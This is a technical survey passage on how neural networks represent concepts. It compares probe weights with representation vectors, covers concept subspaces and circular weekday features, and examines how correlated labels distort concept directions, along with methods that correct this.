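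The same gap appears in neural networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted concepts such as a timestamp into medical images, then compared the embeddings of each image with and without the concept to obtain the concept's true direction. In every layer they tested, the pattern matched this direction better than the classifier's weights did, while the weights better separated images with the concept from those without it. For a two-valued concept, their pattern is the group-mean direction.

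Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap between probe weights and patterns in two language models. They trained 150 probes to predict whether an embedding from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer if copied into a run without such reasoning. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The median cosine between the pattern and the group-mean direction was 0.99. This agreement follows largely from algebra. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, for the classic linear discriminant, converting the weights to a pattern gives exactly the group-mean direction. They also found that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering.

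These results support the claim that reading a concept and representing it require different vectors. They also show that trained probes can cancel unlabelled distractors if those distractors vary in the training data. But the conversion is as sensitive to co-occurring labels as group means are, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated signals.

### Linear representation without linear accessibility

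Garg and colleagues split the idea that networks store concepts linearly into two claims. Linear representation means that embeddings follow the linear model, x = Az. Linear accessibility means that some linear probe recovers each concept's value to within an error ε, for every input with at most s active concepts. Researchers often treat the claims as equivalent, but the three vectors in a plane satisfy linear representation but not linear accessibility when ε is below one third. If only one of the three concepts is active at a time, a nonlinear rule can still recover its value exactly from the embedding's direction and length. Linear accessibility matters for the network's computation as well as for researchers, because a typical layer starts with a linear step and can use a linearly accessible concept immediately.

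Allowing a small error lets a representation hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose at most s concepts are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and each probe reads its own concept correctly. If each probe's inner product with every other concept's representation vector is below ε/s in size, the total cross-talk stays below ε. Noise has to fit within the same tolerance, and Vompa (2026) analyses this trade-off in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts need more dimensions than nonlinear ones.

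Their most surprising result concerns angles. They start with m + 2 unit vectors, c₁ to c_m, a* and b*, which are all nearly orthogonal to one another, and define

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

Every representation vector contains the same multiple of a*, and every probe vector contains the same multiple of b*. The response of probe i to concept j is

$$\langle b_i, a_j\rangle = \langle c_i, c_j\rangle + \lambda\langle c_i, a^*\rangle + \lambda\langle b^*, c_j\rangle + \lambda^2\langle b^*, a^*\rangle.$$

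The first term is 1 if i = j and small otherwise, and the other three terms are always small. The readouts therefore work, although the geometry makes this look unlikely. With λ = 10, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.99, as do any two probe vectors, while a concept's representation vector and its own probe vector have a cosine of about 0.01.

So a table of cosines between representation vectors is not enough to show that concepts are hard to tell apart. But the construction is wasteful, because about 99% of the squared length of each representation vector lies along a*, which does not help distinguish one concept from another. The embedding also contains almost nothing in the direction of b*, so using c_i as the probe instead of b_i would work just as well with about a hundredth of the noise variance. And because the last term has a factor of λ², the starting vectors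 must be much closer to orthogonal than they would without the shared components, which requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues offer the construction as a proof of what is possible and do not suggest that networks arrange concepts this way.

### What limits on length imply

The same paper shows how to rule out such arrangements. If a probe reads its concept correctly, ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1, so the cosine between the probe vector b_i and the representation vector a_i is 1/(‖a_i‖‖b_i‖). If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, this cosine is at least 1/γ². When γ is 1, the two vectors are identical. Since b_i is orthogonal to every other representation vector, a_i is too, so the concepts are orthogonal.

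For exact readouts with a looser limit, the bound on the overlap between two concepts becomes

$$\cos\theta \le \sqrt{1 - 1/\gamma^4}.$$

This constraint loosens quickly. Allowing every vector to be 7.5% longer than 1 permits the 60-degree pair, if the representation and probe vectors share the extra length equally. Small reading errors also allow some overlap. With γ = 1 and an error of 0.01, the cosine between two concepts can reach about 0.15.

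Under this result, only an orthogonal arrangement works when probe and representation vectors both have to be as short as possible. Long probe vectors amplify noise, and long representation vectors use up the embedding's length. The maximum-margin training in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues also favours short probe vectors, because the margin shrinks as the probe vector grows. But the result doesn't require a real network to keep γ close to 1, and slightly longer vectors allow a lot of overlap.

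We can look for this trade-off in sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each learned concept has an encoder vector that detects it, like a probe, and a decoder vector that adds it back, like a representation vector. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analysed the case where the two vectors must be identical and of length 1, with no added constant. In that case, training pushes concepts that are active together towards orthogonality. When the encoder vectors can differ from the decoder vectors, overlap can remain.

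In autoencoders with separate encoders, a concept's encoder and decoder vectors do differ. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between them, with lower values for concepts whose decoder vectors overlap more with others, as expected if the encoders are matched readouts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 for autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-9B, and much lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. If noise were equal in all directions, a correctly scaled probe with a cosine of 0.8 to its representation vector would have about 1.6 times the noise variance of a parallel probe, and one with a cosine of 0.57 would have about 3.1 times. The actual increase may be smaller, because an encoder vector can also tilt away from noisy directions, as the classifier weights do in Haufe and colleagues'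 examples.

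## The view that a concept occupies a subspace

Both views so far give each concept a single representation vector, which suits a concept that is either present or absent. But a concept such as colour has many values, and the vector from red to green may be quite different from the vector from red to blue. The angle between "colour" and "shape" therefore depends on which two colours and which two shapes are chosen, and its cosine can be anything from 0 to 1. The third view compares concept subspaces instead, where a concept's subspace contains all the dimensions along which its values differ.

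### How many dimensions n values span

For a concept with n values, let $\mu_k$ be the mean embedding of the inputs with value k, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the n means. The deviations from this average add up to zero:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\mu_k - \bar\mu) = 0.$$

Each deviation is therefore minus the sum of the others, so together they span at most n − 1 dimensions. When n is 2, this leaves one dimension, the group-mean direction, so single-direction methods are the special case for concepts with two values.

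The number of dimensions r can be smaller than n − 1. If the means for red, green and blue are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), they lie on a line and r is 1. If they are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), they form a triangle and r is 2. On this line, a linear probe's reading for green is always halfway between its readings for red and blue, so no linear probe can give green the highest reading. In the triangle, each colour has a linear probe that gives it the highest reading.

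A concept with more values does not necessarily need more dimensions. Seven weekdays evenly spaced around a circle take up two dimensions instead of the maximum six, and a probe vector that points at Monday still gives Monday the highest reading. However, the gap between Monday and the next-highest day is smaller than it could be in six dimensions. On a circle of radius 1, the probe gives Monday a reading of 1 and its two neighbours 0.62. If the seven days were all equally far apart in six dimensions, the other days would each have a reading of −0.17.

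There is also a practical argument for subspaces. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) model a distribution of vectors for each concept, because the vector a classifier finds varies with the data and the training run.

### Angles between subspaces

Principal angles generalise the angle between two directions to two subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair among directions orthogonal to those already chosen, and so on until one subspace has no directions left. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U_A^\top U_B$.

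Suppose that colour takes up the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and shape the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87). The two planes share one line, the first axis. Then

$$U_A^\top U_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. A researcher who compared the colour direction (0, 1, 0) with the shape direction (1, 0, 0) would get a cosine of 0 and miss the shared line. No probe can tell whether a movement along that line is a change of colour or of shape. When the smallest principal angle $\theta_1$ is above zero, matched readouts exist again, and the noise variance of the worst-affected reading is $\sigma^2/\sin^2\theta_1$, as it was for two single directions.

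For two subspaces of r dimensions, researchers often summarise the angles by the average of their squared cosines:

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{r}\lVert U_A^\top U_B\rVert_F^2.$$

In this example, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) shows that projecting out one subspace also removes this share of squared length, on average, from the axes of the other. The mean can be low even when the subspaces overlap completely in one direction. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one line and are otherwise orthogonal have a mean of only 0.1, although their smallest principal angle is zero.

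The average overlap between random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is r/d. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives this as 0.00078 for four dimensions out of 5,120. Measured overlaps can be far higher. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) compared ten-dimensional subspaces in three language models and found about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression, which both involve emotion. The smallest angle also needs a baseline, because it shrinks between random subspaces as their dimensions increase. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore compares it with the angles between 1,000 random pairs of subspaces of the same dimensions.

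These angles still depend on how researchers estimate the subspaces, just as Zhao and colleagues noticed for directions. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) reports that logistic regression and an erasure method called LEACE found different subspaces for gender in embeddings from the language model BERT. A probe could predict gender from either subspace as accurately as from the whole embedding.

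### Weekdays and months

A set of dimensions may hold one concept or several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition to separate the two cases. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if shifting and rotating its axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, are independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction are parts that never occur together. A feature is irreducible if no such split exists. A circle is irreducible because, under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other.

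Real data fit such definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores for features in a plane. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates (how much information one gives about the other) across all rotations of the plane. The second is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. This share is two thirds for three equally common colours at the corners of a triangle, and two sevenths for seven weekdays evenly spaced around a circle. By this measure, the colours look more like separate concepts than the weekdays do.

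To find candidates, they trained or reused sparse autoencoders for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and grouped decoder vectors with high cosine similarity. They then reconstructed embeddings from each group separately and scored the results. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found that co-occurrence in text can produce such circles.

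Engels and colleagues then intervened on Mistral 7B, which could answer 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They used a linear probe to find the circle in the embedding of the starting day, moved the embedding to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole embedding, so the plane is enough to determine which day the model starts from. But the averaging also removed any other copies of that information, so the test does not show how much the model normally relies on the plane.

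A model may represent the months in a circle without moving around that circle to find an answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues found the subspace that carries the sum and copied its contents from questions about months into plain addition problems. The model then gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month.

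Another open question was whether points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that the embedding of "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday from Monday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved embeddings along a curve fitted through the seven days, and the model's predictions passed smoothly from each day to the next. Moving the embeddings in a straight line instead made the predictions jump between days that are not neighbours.

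Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, showed that this smoothness depends on the layer. They reproduced it near the output, but when they moved the embedding at an early layer, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also found that 99.8% of the variation due to clock time lies outside the weekday plane. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. The weekdays therefore seem to be seven separate states that share a plane. Gupta and colleagues caution that colour and other continuous concepts may behave differently.

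### Affine subspaces and convex regions

Animals and countries have no natural order, so a curve through them would be arbitrary. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, models such concepts as affine subspaces, which are flat like ordinary subspaces but need not pass through the origin. Every point has the form

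$$x = c + Lq,$$

where c is an offset, the r columns of L are orthonormal directions, and q contains the coordinates of the point.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested affine subspaces for animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years in four language models. They collected embeddings from sentences that stop just before a value of the concept, such as "lion", and used the mean of these embeddings as the offset. One of their methods for finding L computes a mean embedding for each value and takes the main directions among the differences between these means. They then picked random points in the affine subspace and blended them into the model's embeddings while it answered unrelated requests. Another language model gave the answers three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, reading fluently and following the request. A fourth score measured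 how many different values of the concept appeared, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of all four.

In Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, the five affine methods scored 1.54 to 1.59, while two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Most of this advantage came from the affine methods' offset from the origin. Random points scattered in every direction around the mean scored 1.39, and one-dimensional affine subspaces did about as well as 16-dimensional ones. Since the single-direction methods used lines through the origin, the comparison partly tests a concept's location rather than its number of dimensions. The scattered points did much worse in the other three models, so the directions mattered more there. For weekdays, a fitted curve scored higher than every affine method in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against at most 1.84) but lower than all of them in Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 against 1.75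 to 1.81).

A concept's values have limits, but an affine subspace extends forever. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that the image encoder DINOv2 embeds each image patch as a sum of points from a few bounded, convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Its corners are typical cases, such as a rabbit in the region for animals. One region might supply the kind of animal, another its position and a third its distance from the camera.

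The network's design makes this plausible. Each attention head, which gathers information from different patches, outputs a weighted average of several vectors, so its output lies in the convex region those vectors enclose. The layer adds the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues also found that about ten corners per image reproduced the embeddings at least as well as a sparse autoencoder. They present the idea as a working hypothesis. If it is right, steering towards a concept should stop working once the embedding reaches the corner, because pushing further takes it outside the region.

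They also prove that the embeddings alone do not generally determine the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles, so the same embeddings could come from three concepts with two values each or two concepts with three values each.

### Bundles of single directions

Someone who holds that each concept has a single direction can apply this ambiguity to every concept subspace. Any r-dimensional subspace is the span of r directions, so what looks like one multidimensional concept could be several one-dimensional concepts. For instance, the colour triangle could consist of three concepts, "red", "green" and "blue", that each have their own direction and never occur together.

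Sparse autoencoders often have different directions for different weekdays, but this is weak support for the reply, because an autoencoder builds everything from single directions, whatever the network does. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an autoencoder can represent a curved structure by using a few directions that are active together for every value, or by giving each direction its own piece of the curve. In Llama-3.1-8B they found a mixture of the two, with far more directions than the structures have dimensions. Cosines between decoder vectors did not show which directions belonged together, so Engels and colleagues, who relied on cosines in their search, may have missed some concepts.

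Patterns of joint activity grouped the directions better, but they cannot show whether the days form one circle or seven separate concepts that exclude each other, because directions for Monday and Thursday would rarely be active together in either case. The arrangement of the days is more informative. There is no reason to expect seven unrelated concepts to lie in calendar order in one plane, and moving an embedding towards Monday within that plane also moves it away from Thursday. However, Gupta and colleagues found gaps between the days, which fit seven separate concepts better than a continuous circle.

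The clearest sign of a bundle is that an experimenter can change one part without changing the others. By this test, the subspace that Llama-3.1-8B uses for a sum seems to be a bundle, though most of its parts are two-dimensional circles. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents a sum on several circles at once, including one that repeats every 5 numbers and one that repeats every 10, along with a single direction for odd versus even. The neurons write to these parts in orthogonal directions. Switching off only the two neurons for odd and even moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected if this removed parity but preserved the sum's approximate size.

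## How co-occurring concepts distort estimated directions, and what correction achieves

Co-occurring labels distort some estimates of a concept direction much more than others.

### Three estimates from the same data

Suppose half the objects in a data set are red and half are round. Among the red objects, 80% are round, compared with 20% of the others. Redness adds (1, 0) to an object's embedding and roundness adds (0, 1), so the representation vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The embeddings also contain noise with a variance of 0.04 in every direction.

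The mean embedding of the red objects is (1, 0.8), because all of them contain the red vector and 80% contain the round one. The mean of the other objects is (0, 0.2). The group-mean direction for red is the difference, (1, 0.6), and by symmetry the direction for round is (0.6, 1). Their cosine is

$$\frac{1\times 0.6 + 0.6\times 1}{1^2 + 0.6^2} = \frac{1.2}{1.36} = 0.88,$$

so two orthogonal concepts appear to be only 28 degrees apart.

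A linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, also accounts for how much each coordinate varies within the groups. Among the red objects, the first coordinate varies only because of noise, with a variance of 0.04. The second also varies because some red objects are round and some are not, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and brings its variance to 0.20. The variances are the same among the objects that are not red. Dividing each entry of the group-mean direction by the matching variance gives the probe vector (1/0.04, 0.6/0.20) = (25, 3), or (1, 0.12) after rescaling. The probe vector for round is (0.12, 1), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.24/1.0144, or about 0.24.

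Joint regression predicts the embedding from both labels at once. In effect, it compares red objects with non-red objects separately among round objects and among the rest. Both comparisons give an average difference of (1, 0), which is the estimated red direction. Its cosine with the estimated round direction is 0.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If there are N objects, 0.4N are red and round, 0.4N are neither, and each of the two mismatched groups has only 0.1N. The difference between two group means has a noise variance of σ²(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), which is 12.5σ²/N for either comparison. Averaging the two comparisons halves this to 6.25σ²/N. If the labels were independent, all four groups would have 0.25N objects and the variance would be 4σ²/N, so co-occurrence multiplies the variance by 1.56. In general the factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the labels,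 here 0.6. The factor is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 25 at 0.98. If every red object were round and every round object red, no estimator could separate the two concepts.

| Estimator | Direction for "red" | Direction for "round" | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group means | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | 0.88 |
| Linear discriminant | (1, 0.12) | (0.12, 1) | 0.24 |
| Joint regression | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

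The discriminant gives probe vectors, while the other two methods estimate representation vectors. Haufe's pattern formula would recover the group means from the discriminant's weights.

### Why a probe uses correlated concepts

The discriminant gives some weight to roundness because round objects are more likely to be red, which helps when noise makes redness hard to read. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.04, the probe for red would be (1, 0.52), and its cosine with the probe for round would be 0.82.

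Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that maximum-margin probes for redness often also use roundness, even when redness alone allows perfect accuracy. Suppose that the first coordinate measures redness and the second measures roundness. There are red objects at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and other objects at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. But the probe (1, 1) also classifies them correctly and has a margin of 1.41, so maximum-margin training chooses it. This happens even though redness and roundness are not positively correlated across the four objects, because they only have to agree for the two objects closest to the redness-only probe's boundary.

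The general proof starts from a probe that uses only the concept's own coordinates, then tilts it slightly by giving the other coordinates a small weight ε. This increases the margin of the closest examples in proportion to ε. Rescaling the probe to its original length reduces the margin by only about ε²/2, which is smaller, and examples further from the boundary can lose some margin without becoming the closest. The condition on the closest examples does not hold in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, where there is no noise and every combination of concepts is equally close to the boundary.

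This result matters for erasure because removing a direction that contains part of another concept damages that concept too. Iterative null-space projection, a common erasure method, trains a probe for an unwanted concept, projects the probe's direction out of the embeddings, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues tested it on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so erasing it should have had no effect. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasure eventually reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation between the two concepts except zero. This loss of accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping early did not reliably prevent the damage, because in a synthetic data set the first projections mixed the two concepts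 and made the classifier *more* sensitive to the unwanted one. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) responds to this problem by estimating the subspaces of the task and the unwanted concept together.

Differences in scale make matters worse. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that maximum-margin training is equivalent to whitening the data and then minimising

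$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the probe's weight on axis k and $\lambda_k$ is the original variance along it. Weights on high-variance axes are therefore cheap, and a confounding concept such as the background of a photograph often varies a great deal. Training on whitened data without the factors $\lambda_k$ removes this preference, and needs no labels for the confounder.

Whitening does not remove the confounder entirely. Holstege and colleagues derive the probe's weights for a model with one relevant feature, one correlated feature and more noise dimensions than examples. If both features have the same scale, the correlated one gets a relative weight of

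$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

in large data sets, for labels of ±1. For the red and round objects, ρ is 0.6 and σ² is 0.16 after rescaling to such labels, and the formula gives 0.12. This is exactly the weight in the linear discriminant. The whitened probe still uses roundness as far as it helps to predict redness.

A probe's accuracy does not show how much it relies on another concept. For example, a score equal to redness plus half of roundness still ranks every red object above every other object. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested this reliance in two language models by editing texts so that only the correlated concept changed. In one experiment, probes classified whether restaurant reviews were positive about the service, and opinions of the service and the food usually matched in the training reviews. For probes in Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically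 as accurate as the best one, reversing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between scores for good and bad service.

The probes' reliance on co-occurring concepts came mainly from the training sample. People use "I" and "my" about equally often in positive and negative product reviews, but when Klein chose a training sample in which these words went with negative reviews, the probes came to rely on them. Balanced training samples removed most of the systematic effect. The restaurant reviews were a partial exception, since shifts of 2% to 28% remained in Qwen. The models seem to store food and service close together, because the directions for the two had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 even when Klein measured food within groups of reviews that agreed about the service.

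### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020), an early attempt to separate concepts, changed the network as well as the estimated directions. It replaced one of an image network's normalisation layers with a layer that whitens the embeddings, then rotates them so that example images of each concept score as high as possible, on average, on an axis reserved for that concept. The rotation keeps the whitened coordinates uncorrelated. Training alternates between the network's usual task and optimising the rotation.

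On Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, four networks stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy after a single extra pass through the data. Chen and colleagues also measured the ratio of the similarity between embeddings of images with different concepts to the similarity between those with the same concept, which fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Training the original network to classify the concepts lowered the ratio only to 0.85, so a network can be trained to tell concepts apart without placing them at right angles.

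But whitening makes the readings of two concepts uncorrelated, and accurate readings of correlated concepts should be correlated. For the red and round objects, perfect readings would have a correlation of 0.6, the same as the labels. If we keep the embeddings fixed, whitening followed by the best rotation gives red the probe vector (1, −0.28). Roundness then lowers the reading for red, although the two concepts are orthogonal in the embedding. Whitening has overcorrected for the lean of the group means towards each other.

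Zhou and Gerych raise a related objection. The rotation fits each axis to the average of a concept's example images, so an "airplane" axis will also respond to sky if most of the examples show airplanes in the sky.

### A penalty on overlap

Erogullari and colleagues leave the network alone and correct the directions after training. They begin with a regression that predicts the embeddings from one label at a time, which gives group-mean directions, and add a penalty for overlap:

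$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2.$$

The rows of C are the m concept directions. If they have length 1, the entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines between them, and the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different concepts. The number α sets the balance between fitting the data and making the directions orthogonal. A variant gives extra weight to chosen pairs, such as those that overlap most.

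Erogullari and colleagues tried this on the 40 attributes in CelebA and on computer-generated bird pictures from the FunnyBirds data set. In the bird pictures, they controlled the co-occurrence by giving each type of beak a 70% chance of appearing with a particular type of tail and splitting the other 30% between the remaining tails. They took embeddings from two image networks and adjusted the concept directions for 300 passes through the data, which made the directions almost completely orthogonal.

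To check that the directions still matched their concepts, they measured the AUROC, the chance that a random picture with a concept scores higher than a random picture without it. It often rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its starting value. Average AUROC was highest, slightly above its value without the penalty, when α was between 0.0001 and 1, and it dropped sharply when α was much larger. The changes varied by concept. In one network, AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young", and barely changed for "black hair".

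The steering tests better show whether the corrected directions isolate concepts. Erogullari and colleagues used a generative model to turn altered embeddings back into pictures. The corrected "necktie" direction added neckties to portraits and introduced far fewer unwanted mustaches and eyeglasses than the original direction did, though this comparison rests on a few example pictures.

In a second, more controlled test, the researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and only 0.5% of the others, so that a network trained to detect blond hair learned to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Subtracting the uncorrected timestamp direction from the embeddings made the network slightly more accurate on pictures that all had timestamps, but much less accurate on clean pictures. With the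 corrected direction, the network did well on both.

Even so, a more orthogonal direction is not always more accurate. The penalty does not account for which concepts co-occur, so it also pushes apart directions that truly overlap. It may miss the true vectors even when they are orthogonal. Suppose redness adds (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), and everything else in the first example stays the same. The group means are now (2, 0.6) and (1.2, 1). The orthogonal pair closest to these two directions misses both true directions by about 17 degrees. The closest pair was exactly right in the original example only because the two concepts were equally common and had effects of equal length.

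### Joint regression with retrained embeddings

In ConceptBasis, Zhou and Gerych treat the distorted estimate and the stored overlap as separate problems. To correct the estimate, they use a joint regression with a small penalty on large coefficients, called ridge regression. If Z contains the labels of N images and X their embeddings, both with mean zero, the estimated representation vectors are the rows of

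$$\hat{A}^\top = \left(\tfrac{1}{N}Z^\top Z + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\tfrac{1}{N}Z^\top X.$$

With λ = 0, this is ordinary joint regression. A positive λ makes the estimates more stable when concepts are rare or strongly correlated, but it leaves some confounding in them. With Zhou and Gerych's value of 0.01, the directions for red and round in the first example would have a cosine of 0.07 instead of 0.

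Joint regression needs a label for every concept on every image. Zhou and Gerych used Google's Gemma 4 model to generate lists of properties for 18,211 training images from THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. They merged phrases that apply to the same kinds of object, such as "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy", and kept the 256 most common concepts. They then used the model to label each concept as present or absent in each image. This second pass found 22.5 properties per image, compared with 8.2 in the first. Without the second pass, the regression would have treated every property missing from an image's initial list as absent from the image.

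To reduce the stored overlap, they trained two small adapter networks that turn the image and caption embeddings of SigLIP 2 Giant into new 256-dimensional embeddings. They trained the adapters mostly to match images with their captions. After each pass through the data, they also estimated all the representation vectors by ridge regression and updated the adapters to reduce the squared cosines between those vectors. This step changes the embeddings themselves, whereas the penalty of Erogullari and colleagues does not.

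The table compares this method with several alternatives. The last column is the score on the test of adding ten attributes.

| Training of the adapters | Directions | Overlap | Addition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | Group means | .171 | .572 |
| Captions only | Partial effects | .111 | .575 |
| Captions only | Partial effects, replaced by the closest orthogonal set | 0 | .657 |
| Captions, and separating group means | Group means | .124 | .620 |
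| Captions, and separating group means | Partial effects | .109 | .518 |
| Captions, and separating partial effects (ConceptBasis) | Partial effects | .057 | .728 |
| Captions, and the addition task itself | Partial effects | .104 | .822 |

Correcting the estimate removed about a third of the measured overlap but barely changed the addition score, from .572 to .575. Co-occurrence had distorted the group means, but that distortion did not cause addition to fail. Addition improved only when training changed the embeddings to separate the right vectors. When adapters were trained to separate group means, addition with partial effects scored .518, below the .575 it scored without that training.

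Ordinary search remained as accurate as before. Every adapter tested placed the right match in the top five about 97% of the time, both when finding an image from its caption and when finding a caption from its image.

Making the directions exactly orthogonal after training gave .657, about half of the gain from .575 to .728. The embeddings still contain the original overlapping representation vectors, so readings along the orthogonal directions contain cross-talk. Matched readouts could cancel it, but the comparison does not include them. They might not have done well, because 256 concepts in 256 dimensions leave each probe vector little room to avoid the other concepts, and the readings could be very noisy.

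Training directly on the addition task gave a better score than ConceptBasis, but ConceptBasis improved addition without such training. Its less entangled directions may also help with edits, though Zhou and Gerych did not test this.

### The cost to reading a single concept

Group means (AUROC .907) and the adapters trained on the addition task (.900) both detect single concepts better than ConceptBasis does (.868). Part of the gap between group means and ConceptBasis may be harmless, because group-mean directions also pick up correlated concepts, which helps detection when the test data has the same correlations. In the example of red and round objects with a noise variance of 1, the true direction for redness, (1, 0), gives an AUROC of 0.76 and the group-mean direction gives 0.79. In a test set where redness and roundness are independent, the group-mean direction falls to 0.72 and the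 true direction stays at 0.76. Zhou and Gerych's test images presumably contained much the same co-occurrences as their training images, so their comparison does not distinguish losing the help of correlated concepts from losing real information about the concept itself.

SpLiCE, which describes an image embedding as a sum of a few word vectors, had an AUROC of only .536, close to guessing, when compared with ConceptBasis. On average, SpLiCE used about 13 or 14 words per image, and the word for a concept had a weight of zero in 92.7% of the images that showed the concept. For a picture of a tiger, it used "tiger" and "wildlife" but not "animal". Once "tiger" is in the sum, "animal" adds little to the reconstruction, so SpLiCE can leave out a correct concept. Because SpLiCE aims to reconstruct embeddings and used a different image encoder, its low score is weak evidence of how overlap affects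 ConceptBasis. The score does show that a good reconstruction can give misleading readings of individual concepts.

### Confounders without labels

If nobody had labelled roundness in the first example, regression on redness alone would give (1, 0.6), the same as the group means. If roundness were labelled but one in ten of those labels were wrong at random, joint regression would give (1, 0.28) for red, so almost half of the distortion would remain. Label errors therefore matter for ConceptBasis, whose labels come from a language model.

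Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to detect when concepts are missing from the labelled set. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's embeddings among the labelled concepts and the network's target, and reports how much remains unexplained. A large remainder may mean that an important concept is missing, but it may also mean that the network represents a labelled concept nonlinearly.

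When several concepts could explain the same variance, ICON attributes it to the one that contributes most. To test this, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without microscope borders, then examined it with images in which a border often appeared with melanoma. As this correlation grew, the border's share of the importance scores from linear probes rose to as much as 12%. ICON's figure stayed below 1% in the last two layers, which is correct because the classifier saw no borders in training and so could not have learned to rely on them.

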